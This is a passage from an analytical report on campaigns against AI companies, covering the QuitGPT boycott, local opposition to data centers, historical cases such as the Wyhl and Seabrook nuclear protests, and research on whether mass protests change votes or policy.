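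AI boycotts differ most from the campaign against GM food in what people switch to. A supermarket that dropped GM soya could sell ordinary soya instead, but someone who gives up ChatGPT usually moves to another chatbot. A boycott can therefore punish one AI company for behaving worse than its rivals, but it does little about a complaint that applies to all of them.

### Who pays for AI

OpenAI depends on the public more than most of its rivals. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, it has roughly 50 million paying subscribers and aims for revenue of about $30 billion in 2026. In the newsletter's hypothetical scenario, 10 million people stop using the free version and OpenAI loses 500,000 paying subscribers as a result. That would cost it about $10 million a month, which over a full year is 0.4% of its revenue target.

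Google and Meta pay for their AI largely with advertising revenue, so a person who avoids Google's Gemini chatbot but still uses Google Search and YouTube costs the company almost no revenue. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which are slower to switch if they have built a model into their own software. Businesses can also cancel one product while spending more on another. Data from the payments company Ramp, reported by The Information, showed more businesses cancelling chatbot subscriptions while their payments for direct access to AI models kept growing.

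Individual subscribers can leave easily, and many do. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a Harvard study of card payments by 174 million consumers. In April 2026, only 2.9% paid for a major AI service. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each kept between 20% and 45% of their subscribers for a year. Customers increasingly saw the services as close substitutes and tended to switch when a company released a new model.

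Such high turnover makes it easy to recruit for a boycott but hard to see its effect. Even a company that keeps 45% of its customers over a year loses an average of about 46,000 a month for every million it starts with. If 40,000 people cancelled in the month of a boycott, some of them would have left anyway.

Governments are also large customers, but they can use their buying power against a company that campaigners admire. When Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models in February 2026, the Trump administration labelled it a "supply chain risk", as FOX 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports.

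### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, the best-known boycott of an AI company, began in early 2026 after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a group supporting President Trump. The organisers, a loose coalition of activists, also objected to OpenAI's government contracts. Thousands of people pledged online to quit ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

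The boycott grew quickly after February 27, when OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal. QuitGPT accused OpenAI of opening the way to "killer robots and mass surveillance" (Euronews, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that the contract included technical safeguards. On March 3, boycott supporters demonstrated outside the company's headquarters in San Francisco.

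Estimates of the boycott's size then climbed rapidly. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) treated that number as cancellations, and the campaign's website later claimed more than 1.2 million participants. On March 9, Bhargava (2026) wrote in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* that over 2.5 million people had deleted ChatGPT, but didn't show how they had been counted. None of these figures is a count of closed accounts. People who join a boycott online may never have paid for ChatGPT, or may keep using it.

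There is better evidence that people tried a rival. Anthropic's Claude became the most popular app in Apple's App Store, according to Bhargava. That ranking reflects downloads, but a person can install Claude and keep ChatGPT.

Even the highest estimate implies a modest loss. If 2.5 million people had each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or 2% of its revenue target. If only one in twenty had been paying, the loss would have been 0.1%. Publicity may have done more harm than cancellations, as King's research suggests. But OpenAI's own employees were objecting to the Pentagon's terms in the same weeks, so it is hard to credit customers with any change the company made to the contract. In June QuitGPT was still urging people to delete ChatGPT (Caswell 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*).

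The boycott suited its original complaint, because customers could move to a company that had refused the Pentagon's terms. It would work less well against concentrated power, because it moves money from one large AI developer to another. It would also work less well against job losses, because an employer can replace a clerk with either Claude or ChatGPT. Customers angry about lost jobs might do better to boycott the employer. In 2025 many users of the language app Duolingo threatened to delete it after its chief executive said the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Its daily users still grew by about 40% in the year to that summer, but this was at the bottom of the company's forecast range, and the chief executive partly blamed the backlash.

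### Lenders and shareholders

AI companies need outside money to build data centers, so their lenders and investors may look like better targets than their users. In June, according to Caswell, OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public. The sale would give OpenAI a share price that could fall and investors who worry about bad publicity.

The method that worked against J.P. Stevens is harder to use against technology companies. Stevens was one of a New York bank's thousands of customers, but an AI company may be among its backers' most valuable investments. At Meta and Google, the founders control most of the votes, so other shareholders cannot replace the directors.

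Workers are connected to this money through their pensions. Blackstone, which joined the building trades in opposing moratoriums on data centers, invests for many public pension funds, whose members include teachers and nurses. But American law generally requires pension trustees to act in their members' financial interest. Trustees who refused to finance a data center because AI threatens jobs might breach that duty. Their refusal would be easier to defend if they made it because residents were likely to block the site.

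## Local campaigns to block construction

A company usually needs a town council's consent to build a data center, though it can sell a chatbot nationwide without asking one. Council members may have won their seats by a few hundred votes, so 300 angry people at a hearing can change their minds.

Campaigns against a building site also have less of a free-rider problem. Noise, traffic and lower house prices affect a few hundred households, whose members may already know each other from school or church. They can see who comes to meetings, which makes others more likely to come.

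Opponents tend to have their best chance of stopping a project early, when stopping it does the company the least harm. Suppose a developer has borrowed $500 million at 8% to buy land and equipment. Each month of delay then costs it about $3.3 million in interest, while the residents may be paying one lawyer. But a developer that has borrowed so much normally has most of its permits. A year earlier, it might have spent only $5 million on studies and an option to buy the land. Residents could have stopped it more easily then, but it would have lost only the $5 million and could have tried the next county.

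### Steps at which a project can fail

Local campaigns usually start with zoning, because a council has to rezone farmland or grant a special permit before anyone can build a data center there. A council can also reverse an approval. In April 2024, the board of Peculiar, Missouri, approved a $1.5 billion data center by 6 votes to 0. Six months later, after an outcry over a confidentiality agreement between the town and the developer, the board unanimously removed data centers from the town's zoning code. Gutierrez (2026) describes this case and 45 others in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, written for Carbon Direct, a consultancy that advises developers and has since renamed itself Relae.

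A site also needs electricity, and getting it can involve a utility, state regulators and sometimes a pipeline. Oracle and its partner planned to generate their own power from gas for a campus in New Mexico. State officials received about 7,155 comments on the air permits and ordered a public hearing. The state land office refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators later opened a full review of the route. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) now expect the campus to get its first power in 2029, although Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

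Opponents can also oppose tax breaks. Some cities use the future property taxes from a development to pay for the roads and pipes it needs. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require a public vote on any such arrangement above $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). A rich company may build without the subsidy, so this tactic is more likely to change a project's terms than to stop it.

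Opponents can overturn an approval through elections and lawsuits. In February 2023 the council of Warrenton, Virginia, voted 4 to 3 to grant Amazon a permit, despite its planning commission's advice and opposing testimony from the actor Robert Duvall. Opponents sued for the town's records. In November 2024, according to Gutierrez, voters removed all four council members who had supported the permit. The new council reversed the approval, and a court later ruled the permit illegal.

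Developers also sue. When the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data center in 2025, the developer sued and the township settled. Fortune (2026) reports that construction of the $16 billion project went ahead.

Many disputes end before an official decision. In 20 of the 46 cases Gutierrez studied, the developer withdrew before a formal vote, while local boards refused only seven projects outright.

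### Wyhl and Seabrook

Opponents of nuclear power took many of the same steps in the 1970s. In 1973 the West German state of Baden-Württemberg chose Wyhl, a village near the French border, as the site for a reactor. Winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would block the sun and damage their grapes. In January 1975, 55% of the village's voters supported selling the land, but people in the surrounding villages had no vote. Opponents occupied the site on February 18, a day after work began, and police removed them two days later. On February 23 about 28,000 people came to protest, and many of them retook the site. They held it for about eight months.

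The occupation ended when the state agreed to pause construction while the courts considered the case. A court withdrew the building permit in 1977, and a higher court restored it in 1982. By then forecasts of electricity demand had fallen. In 1983 the state's leader said the plant would not be needed for another decade, and it was never built. The protesters had delayed construction long enough for the economic case for the plant to weaken.

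The local utility planned two reactors at Seabrook, New Hampshire, for a little under $1 billion. Residents voted against them in 1976, but regulators let construction begin. On May 1, 1977, police started arresting about 1,400 people who had occupied the site with a group called the Clamshell Alliance. Many were held in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks, and construction continued.

The Seabrook project's finances then got much worse. In 1979 New Hampshire barred the utility from charging customers for a plant that was not yet running. Interest rates rose, and regulators demanded costly changes after the Three Mile Island accident that year. The company gave up on the second reactor in 1984 and filed for bankruptcy in 1988. The first reactor was ready in 1986 but did not receive a full licence until 1990, partly because Massachusetts refused to take part in evacuation planning.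 It cost more than $6 billion and still produces electricity.

Protest was probably not the main reason that American utilities stopped building reactors. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year before 1973 to less than 3% afterwards. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, including many at sites with no large protest. But the causes are hard to separate completely, because opponents' lawsuits and demands for stricter rules lengthened construction, which increased the interest utilities had to pay.

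France also had large protests, but it completed dozens of reactors. In a 1986 comparison of four countries, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt attributed much of the difference to political institutions. French opponents had few hearings or courts where they could delay a project, while American and West German opponents had many. If Kitschelt was right, opponents' success depends more on the number of steps at which they can intervene than on the size of their protests.

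People still disagree about whether stopping reactors was good. Germany closed its last three in 2023. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the country's earlier closures had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution from the coal plants that replaced the lost power. Supporters of the closures point to the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima and to waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years.

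### Amazon's headquarters in Queens

In November 2018 Amazon announced that it would put half of its second headquarters in Long Island City, in Queens, New York. It promised 25,000 well-paid jobs in return for about $3 billion in public subsidies. The building trades and the union for cleaners and doormen supported the plan because they expected their members to build the offices and work in them. The Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union, the Teamsters and neighbourhood groups opposed it. The two unions wanted Amazon to stay neutral when its warehouse workers organised, but an Amazon executive refused to agree to this at a council hearing in January 2019.

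The state had arranged for the project to avoid the city council's usual land-use vote, but a little-known state board still had to approve it, and any voting member could veto it. In early February, State Senate leaders nominated Michael Gianaris, a Queens senator who opposed the plan, to the board. Amazon cancelled the headquarters on February 14. In a Siena College poll that week, 56% of New York State voters supported the deal and 36% opposed it, so the opponents had won without majority support among the state's voters.

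New York saved the subsidies it had offered and lost most of the promised jobs, although Amazon soon leased Manhattan offices for 1,500 people without the special deal. The unions that wanted Amazon to stay neutral in union drives gained nothing in the warehouses. Their allies could stop Amazon from building in Queens, but the company chose to leave rather than change how it treated organisers elsewhere.

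### Counting the data center campaigns

Opposition to data centers has spread much faster than opposition to nuclear power did. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs, tracks it using local news, petitions and official records. Its first report counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states, according to Exponent (2025). Fortune reports that the count rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. Growth then almost stopped, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 843 groups in 49 states by mid-2026. These counts don't measure how many people belong to each group.

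Estimates of the investment affected vary widely. The table compares Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and its second-quarter count with Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) and Relae's figures, as reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Source | Period in 2026 | Projects | Announced value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
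| Data Center Watch | January to March | 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April to June | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap News | July to September | Not given | About $130 billion | Cancelled after sustained opposition |
| Relae, in McLaren | July to September | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped by community opposition |

One of the two estimates for July to September is twice the other. Heatmap counts projects that developers cancelled after sustained opposition, but some may have failed for other reasons. Relae's earlier study excluded projects that failed because of problems such as getting a grid connection. Data Center Watch's totals include delayed projects, which may go ahead later, so they don't measure how much opponents stopped.

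Most of the values are developers' announced budgets, which may include money they never raised. Heatmap thinks its total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose a planned investment. Gutierrez's figure of more than $170 billion for 46 projects since 2024 is the top of a range that starts at $137 billion. Fourteen of those projects had only stalled.

It can be unclear whether local opposition caused a project's delay or withdrawal. In *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, Data Center Watch warned that blaming delays on opposition alone oversimplifies them. Exponent noted that several large projects on its early list had faced no local opposition, and that the companies had withdrawn them and proposed something similar nearby.

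Heatmap counts $260 billion in cancelled projects for the first nine months of 2026. That equals about 9% of the investment companies plan, which Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* puts at about $3 trillion for 3,146 American projects due to start between 2026 and 2030.

The public mostly sides with the opponents. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53% opposed a nuclear plant. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) puts opposition at 61% in the summer, up from 49% in early spring. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did, which probably explains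 much of the difference between the two surveys.

### Google in Franklin Township

In early 2025, people in Franklin Township, a partly rural area of Indianapolis, learned that a company called Deep Meadow Ventures wanted to build a data center on farmland. For nearly six months they did not know who owned the company. A resident filed a public records request, which prompted a reporter at the local public broadcaster WFYI to investigate. On July 1 the reporter revealed that Google owned it.

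Opposition grew quickly after that among both Republicans and Democrats. Residents worried about losing farmland and about how much water and electricity the $1 billion project would use, and they resented the secrecy. In August the city's development commission voted for the rezoning while a crowd chanted "Sellouts!" The final decision belonged to the elected City-County Council, which met in September as protesters outside told Google to go away. Google withdrew minutes before the vote.

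Because Google withdrew its rezoning request, it could apply again in three months. If the council had refused the request, Google would have had to wait a year. That April, officials in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, had voted 5 to 2 against letting a developer withdraw its proposal for a data center and gas plant, and then 6 to 1 to reject the project.

Gutierrez calls Franklin Township the clearest example of how secrecy, rather than a project's merits, can decide its future. But openness might not have saved the project. In Monroe County, Georgia, officials publicly refused to sign a confidentiality agreement with Google over one project. Several hundred residents still came to oppose another, a $6 billion data center, in August 2025, and the county board rejected it 5 to 0.

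### The votes of November 3, 2026

On the day of the congressional elections, 41 local measures about data centers were on the ballot in ten states. Opponents of data centers won all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Urbana and several other Ohio towns banned data centers completely, while Conneaut, Defiance and others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin community chose to require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million.

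Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters overall opposed the data centers. That is slightly above Gallup's national figure, as one would expect in places where people had already organised. Citizens started more than half of the measures. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that a group called Conserve Ohio supported ten Ohio towns that put the limits in their charters, and all ten measures passed. The group also helped communities write their proposals.

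Some of the 41 results were weaker than they looked. Several votes in Illinois and one in New Jersey were only advisory, so officials could ignore them. Other places restricted data centers before anyone had proposed one. Independence County in Arkansas had already done so in August, with a moratorium that lasts through 2031, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Such bans block no current projects, although they leave companies fewer places to build.

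### What the wins achieve

There is little sign so far that local campaigns have slowed AI. Knuhtsen and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells data center forecasts to investors, reported in June 2026 that they had barely changed their forecast for the year. Over six months, it moved by about 1% for sites the largest technology companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they rent. Most cancelled projects had no equipment on order and no grid connection. None of the four Indiana counties that had passed moratoriums by April contained a data center.

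This evidence is more informative about 2026 than about later years. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, and they already expected early-stage projects to open in 2028 or later. A cancellation this year would therefore have little effect on this year's capacity. Their article also came out before the third-quarter cancellations and before New York and Texas paused many new projects. A shortage could still appear around 2028, but companies have time to find other sites.

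According to SemiAnalysis, large developers keep land in several places and often withdraw before a vote because a public rejection would encourage opponents in other counties. They then redesign the project or move it. After Google proposed a data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighbouring city of Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium, Data Center Watch reports, presumably to avoid becoming the next site.

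Campaigns may push data centers towards places less able to resist. Of the 46 projects Gutierrez studied, only two were in areas with a high concentration of low-income residents by the federal government's measure, and four in areas with a high concentration of people of colour. Gutierrez concludes that the communities most at risk rarely win. But the study did not examine projects that went ahead, so it cannot show whether poorer communities lost more often or simply had fewer projects to fight.

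Local bans could help the largest AI companies against smaller rivals. A company that owns land in ten counties can build elsewhere if it loses one site, while a start-up with a single site may not survive a two-year delay. Existing data centers would also become more valuable if new ones were harder to build. People who oppose data centers because they think a few firms have too much power could therefore make those firms harder to challenge.

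Neighbours can gain a lot without slowing AI. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water-recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year. In a deal with the utility Entergy, Meta is paying for the power plant that its data center needs. Deals like these address the concerns that most opponents mention. Half of the opponents Gallup asked mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Concerns about AI itself made up most of the rest.

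The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months while opinions of AI barely changed. People who used AI heavily were almost as likely to oppose a data center as people who never used it. A campaign about jobs therefore cannot assume that everyone who votes against a data center agrees with the campaign. In Gallup's survey, people mainly cited jobs as a reason to build, and more than half of those who wanted a data center nearby said it would create jobs.

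Complaints about secrecy are closer to the complaint about concentrated power. Residents of Franklin Township were angry that one of the world's richest companies had hidden its name while asking their city for permission to build. But while a council can limit noise and water use or refuse the building, it has no authority over what the company does with its computers. For example, a ban on running software that replaces insurance clerks would be nearly impossible to enforce and easy to challenge in court.

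## What mass protest changes

People who object to what AI companies do with their software, and not only to their buildings, often march hoping that a company or the national government will respond. A march can draw attention to a complaint, change opinions, bring in recruits, shift votes or change policy, and it can do any of these without the others. For example, millions of people might hear about a march for a law on hospital software and support the law, but still vote based on taxes.

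It is hard to measure what a march achieves. A town that already dislikes the government will probably have a large march and then vote against the government, even if the march changed nobody's mind. Comparing towns with large and small marches would therefore credit the marches with votes that would have been cast anyway. To avoid this, some economists compare rallies that were rained on with rallies that stayed dry, because rain keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics.

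### Rain on the Tea Party

On April 15, 2009, the US tax filing deadline, the conservative Tea Party movement held more than 500 rallies against the government. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, compared 588 counties that got at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that got less. They adjusted for how often it rains in each county in April, since wet places might differ politically from dry ones.

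Rain cut attendance by about half. In a county of 100,000 people, the estimates imply that rain kept about 82 people away from the rally and that about 1,040 fewer people voted Republican in the congressional elections of November 2010. That works out to 12 or 13 Republican votes for each extra protester. The Democratic vote hardly changed, so the rallies seem to have brought out conservative voters who would otherwise have stayed at home.

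The dry counties also had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers in 2010, and good weather in 2009 roughly doubled the size of the next year's rallies. In a survey shortly before the election, 12% of people strongly supported the movement, and support was about six points higher in districts where the rally had stayed dry. Local newspapers in rainy areas ran 20–25% fewer articles about the Tea Party in the week of the rallies. That gap mostly closed afterwards but reopened around a few later events. Of the 24 congressional votes that a conservative group scored in 2010, representatives from dry districts took the conservative side in about one more than those from rainy districts.

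In his 2017 blog post *When do protests affect policy?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman was sceptical. Rain usually falls on neighbouring counties at the same time. If one storm soaks 50 counties, they provide evidence closer to one coin toss than to 50, so 2,758 counties provide much less evidence than they appear to. Madestam and colleagues had tried to deal with this by repeating the analysis with rain on other April days between 1980 and 2008. None of those days produced as large an overall effect as the day of the rallies.

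The method also assumes that rain affected votes only by keeping people away from the rallies. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, lists 194 ways that assumption might fail in studies that use the weather, and calculates that many could overturn published results. The tests on other dates partly answer this objection too, because if April rain affected elections by some route unrelated to the rallies, it should have done so on other days. But rain on the day of the rallies may also have discouraged reporters or spoiled the event for those who came, as Madestam and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence that the rallies mattered is therefore stronger than the evidence for the figure of 12 votes per protester.

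### The protests of the 1960s

Civil rights protests sharply increased public attention to civil rights. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans called civil rights the country's most important problem. By mid-1963, as protests grew ahead of the March on Washington, 48% did (Wasow 2020, *Agenda Seeding*). The figure then fell almost as fast.

To measure the effect on votes, Wasow looked at counties within 100 miles of a Black-led protest in the two years before a presidential election, and matched them with similar counties that had none nearby. The Democrats, whose national leaders had supported civil rights laws, did about 1.6 percentage points better near nonviolent protests and 2.2 to 5.4 points worse near violent ones.

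Wasow applied the rainfall method only to the riots that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. In counties that were at least 90% white, it suggests that the riots reduced the Democratic vote share that November by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Simpler comparisons of counties near and far from the same riots gave estimates of less than two points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even a loss of about two points could have changed the election result. When Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the riots, the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the runs.

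The evidence on nonviolent protest is weaker because it depends only on matching counties with similar populations, which can still differ in ways that census figures miss, such as having a sympathetic local newspaper. The Poor People's Campaign, a nonviolent protest that King was planning when he died, does not fit the pattern. It had no discernible overall effect on the congressional elections of 1968 or 1970, and in the South it was associated with lower turnout and fewer Democratic votes.

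### Later marches

About three million people joined the Women's March on January 21, 2017, the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women’s March on the U.S. House Election*, applied the rainfall method to the march but found that rain did not predict attendance. They then used an algorithm to search 50 weather measures for a better predictor, which turned out to be temperature. Using temperature, they estimated that 1,000 extra marchers in a county led to about 3,000 more votes in 2018 for candidates who were women or from ethnic minorities. White women received most of these votes.

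Searching through 50 measures is more likely to turn up a chance pattern than testing one. The pattern is also odd because unusually warm weather went with smaller marches, perhaps because people preferred to do other things on a mild January Saturday. However, January temperatures in earlier years did not predict attendance in 2017, which supports the finding.

Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, reviewed this study and four other natural experiments, and rejected one, on the Black Lives Matter protests that began in May 2020 after a police officer murdered George Floyd. Rain about a month before the protests predicted the presidential vote almost as well as rain during them, so the method was probably measuring something other than the protests' effect. Dickens was more impressed by a study of the first Earth Day in 1970. People in places that stayed dry that day were more likely to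 support environmental spending years later, and rain on the days around it made no such difference.

Dickens, who disclosed a donation to PauseAI US, estimated a 90% chance that protests work in some contexts. But the review's combined estimate of votes per protester is based on only the Tea Party and the Women's March. Researchers have also tended to study famous protests, which may have had unusually large effects.

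In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) studied 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects from gun control to a possible war with Iran. They tracked tweets, Google searches and large surveys before and after each wave began, and compared counties that had many protesters with counties that had few. Online interest jumped, then returned to normal within two weeks, and opinions and voting intentions barely changed.

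The protests after Floyd's death were the exception. They coincided with more liberal views on race and more support for the Democrats, though some of these results depended on the method. Size does not explain the difference, because the 2017 Women's March and the 2018 March for Our Lives, which called for gun control, drew more people. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, a revised version of the paper, suggests that protests that break rules have more effect than orderly ones. One exception among 14 is weak evidence for that, and people may have been reacting to the video of Floyd's death more than to the protests.

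These findings conflict less than they seem to. A survey taken two weeks after a march can detect changes of opinion, but it would miss the effect of a new local group that gets its neighbours to vote 18 months later, which is how the Tea Party rallies seem to have worked. It would also miss slow effects on young people. Gethin and Pons point out that the Earth Day study found a lasting change only among people who were of school age in 1970. Because these effects take time, a campaign that wants a law this year has less reason for optimism than one that can wait.

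### The 3.5% figure

Organisers sometimes say that a movement cannot fail once 3.5% of the population joins it. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth popularised this figure, which was Chenoweth's own, in a 2013 talk. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan had collected data on campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. No campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak.

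Chenoweth later identified exceptions to the 3.5% rule in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, where the monarchy survived mass protests with the help of Saudi troops. Most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%, and few campaigns of any kind did, so the rule rests on a small number of cases. High turnout may also be partly a result of a campaign's success, since people are more willing to join when a government already looks likely to fall. Nonviolent campaigns have recently succeeded less often than at any time in more than a century, according to later work by Chenoweth that Gethin and Pons cite.

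If 3.5% of Americans, about 12 million people, marched against AI companies, politicians would notice, but Chenoweth's data on campaigns against governments would not predict the result. A government falls when soldiers and officials stop obeying it, whereas an AI company can keep operating as long as its staff, customers and lenders stay, and most of them might never meet a protester. The first Earth Day drew about 10% of Americans, nearly three times the supposed 3.5% threshold, and environmental groups still had to work for each law that followed.

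### The nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s, American campaigners built a mass following around a technical danger that few of their supporters had experienced. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote their founding statement in 1980, calling on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could understand this freeze without knowing how missiles differed. Supporters could answer critics who accused them of wanting the United States to disarm alone, because the freeze would bind both countries.

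On June 12, 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, up to a million people gathered in New York's Central Park for what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. Nine states approved referendums that year for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and only Arizona voted one down. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected a similar measure that October.

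New American missiles began arriving in Western Europe the next month. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze.

In 1987, however, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based medium-range missiles. For those weapons, the treaty went further than a freeze. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the antinuclear movement much of the credit. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, also thinks the campaign influenced Reagan. In 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons if arms control remained an issue.

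Reagan told protesters "I'm with you" in April 1982, then claimed that autumn, after the movement had grown, that the Soviets had manipulated them. Harrison describes these events in the reverse order.

Other historians emphasise Reagan's long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons, or Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and accepted terms that his predecessors had refused. Reagan first proposed removing the medium-range missiles in November 1981, seven months before the New York march, though huge protests had already taken place in Western Europe. The American movement had shrunk well before the treaty, so direct pressure from it cannot explain the signing. The movement may still have shown Reagan and his advisers that voters wanted an agreement.

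PauseAI's demand resembles that of the nuclear freeze campaign, which also asked rival powers to stop at the same point. The freeze campaigners had the advantage that the public knew what a nuclear bomb had done to Hiroshima, and they didn't have to ask supporters to give up a product they used at work.

### Six cases of restraint

Harrison estimated how much protest contributed to restraining technology in six areas. Each estimate is the chance of an outcome with the protests minus its chance without them. For example, if Germany had a 70% chance of closing its reactors with protests and a 50% chance without them, the estimate would be 20 percentage points.

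| Area | Outcome | Protest's contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Climate engineering | Harvard's test flight in Sweden cancelled | 30–60 |
| | British experiment cancelled | 10–30 |
| Nuclear weapons | Kazakhstan gives up its weapons | 5–15 |
| | Sweden abandons its programme | 1–15 |
| | Reagan's shift on arms control | 20–40 |
| | The treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Fossil fuels | Stricter British climate policies in 2019 | 40–70 |
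| Nuclear power | Germany's phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer | National bans in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| | Stricter international rules from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Genetically modified crops | Europe's halt to approvals in the late 1990s | 30–50 |

These numbers are personal judgements made after two to four hours of research on each case, and Harrison had taken part in AI protests. They also come from a search for cases where somebody had restrained a technology, so they cannot show how often protesters fail.

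Harrison counts public advocacy as protest, and some of the cases involved no crowd. In one, Harvard researchers wanted to fly a balloon to test equipment for spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. In 2021 Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, published a letter against the flight, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put it on hold. A university could give up the flight with little loss, but Harrison expects companies that have invested heavily in AI to be harder to influence.

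The CFC case also looks less encouraging for AI campaigners on closer inspection. By the mid-1980s, the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from selling CFC substitutes and supported an international treaty. AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell in place of their most powerful models.

Protesters in Kazakhstan had a clearer effect on nuclear testing than on the country's later decision to give up its nuclear weapons. Their movement began in 1989, when Kazakhstan was still part of the Soviet Union, and forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. The test site closed in 1991. People living near the site had a specific demand, an end to the tests, which the government could meet at once.

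### AI protests in London and San Francisco

In late February 2026, people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google in what Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* called Britain's biggest AI protest so far. Attendance peaked at about 300, and the organisers counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards.

PauseAI ran the London march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. One of Pull the Plug's founders also helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Marchers talked about data centers, stolen artwork and extinction. A reporter covering the march expected them to bring up that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but those asked had not been following it. This suggests the organisers had reached people well outside the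 AI world.

The March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office was smaller than the one in London. Some demands in San Francisco go further than PauseAI's. In July 2025, the local group Stop AI called a demonstration to demand that the government shut down OpenAI and permanently ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can (Shu, 2025, *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*).

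Workers whose jobs are at risk have marched for narrower aims. In July 2025, voice actors in Mexico City demanded rules on consent, credit and royalties for cloned voices, after a public agency used a dead actor's voice without permission. City legislators already had similar proposals before them. A month earlier, animators protested at a festival in Annecy, France, with support from more than 20 European unions.

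All these crowds were small compared with the interest in data centers. Several hundred people opposed one project in Monroe County, Georgia, which has about 30,000 residents, while London has around nine million.

### Whether small protests grow

Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told Transformer that a tiny protest eight months earlier had led to the London march, which would be "tiny compared to what comes next". By Shu's count, about 60 people attended the earlier protest, in June 2025, so turnout grew fivefold. Two protests are far too few to establish a trend, and an extra group recruited for the second. If turnout did keep growing fivefold every eight months, more than 900,000 people would march in mid-2029.

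The Tea Party study offers some support for Miller's view, because better-attended rallies in 2009 led to larger ones in 2010. But the average county with a Tea Party rally had about 815 protesters, so the London march would have been small by comparison, and hundreds of other rallies took place on the same day. The study also implies that a poorly attended rally leaves a weaker movement than a well-attended one, but it cannot show whether a poorly attended rally is worse than none.

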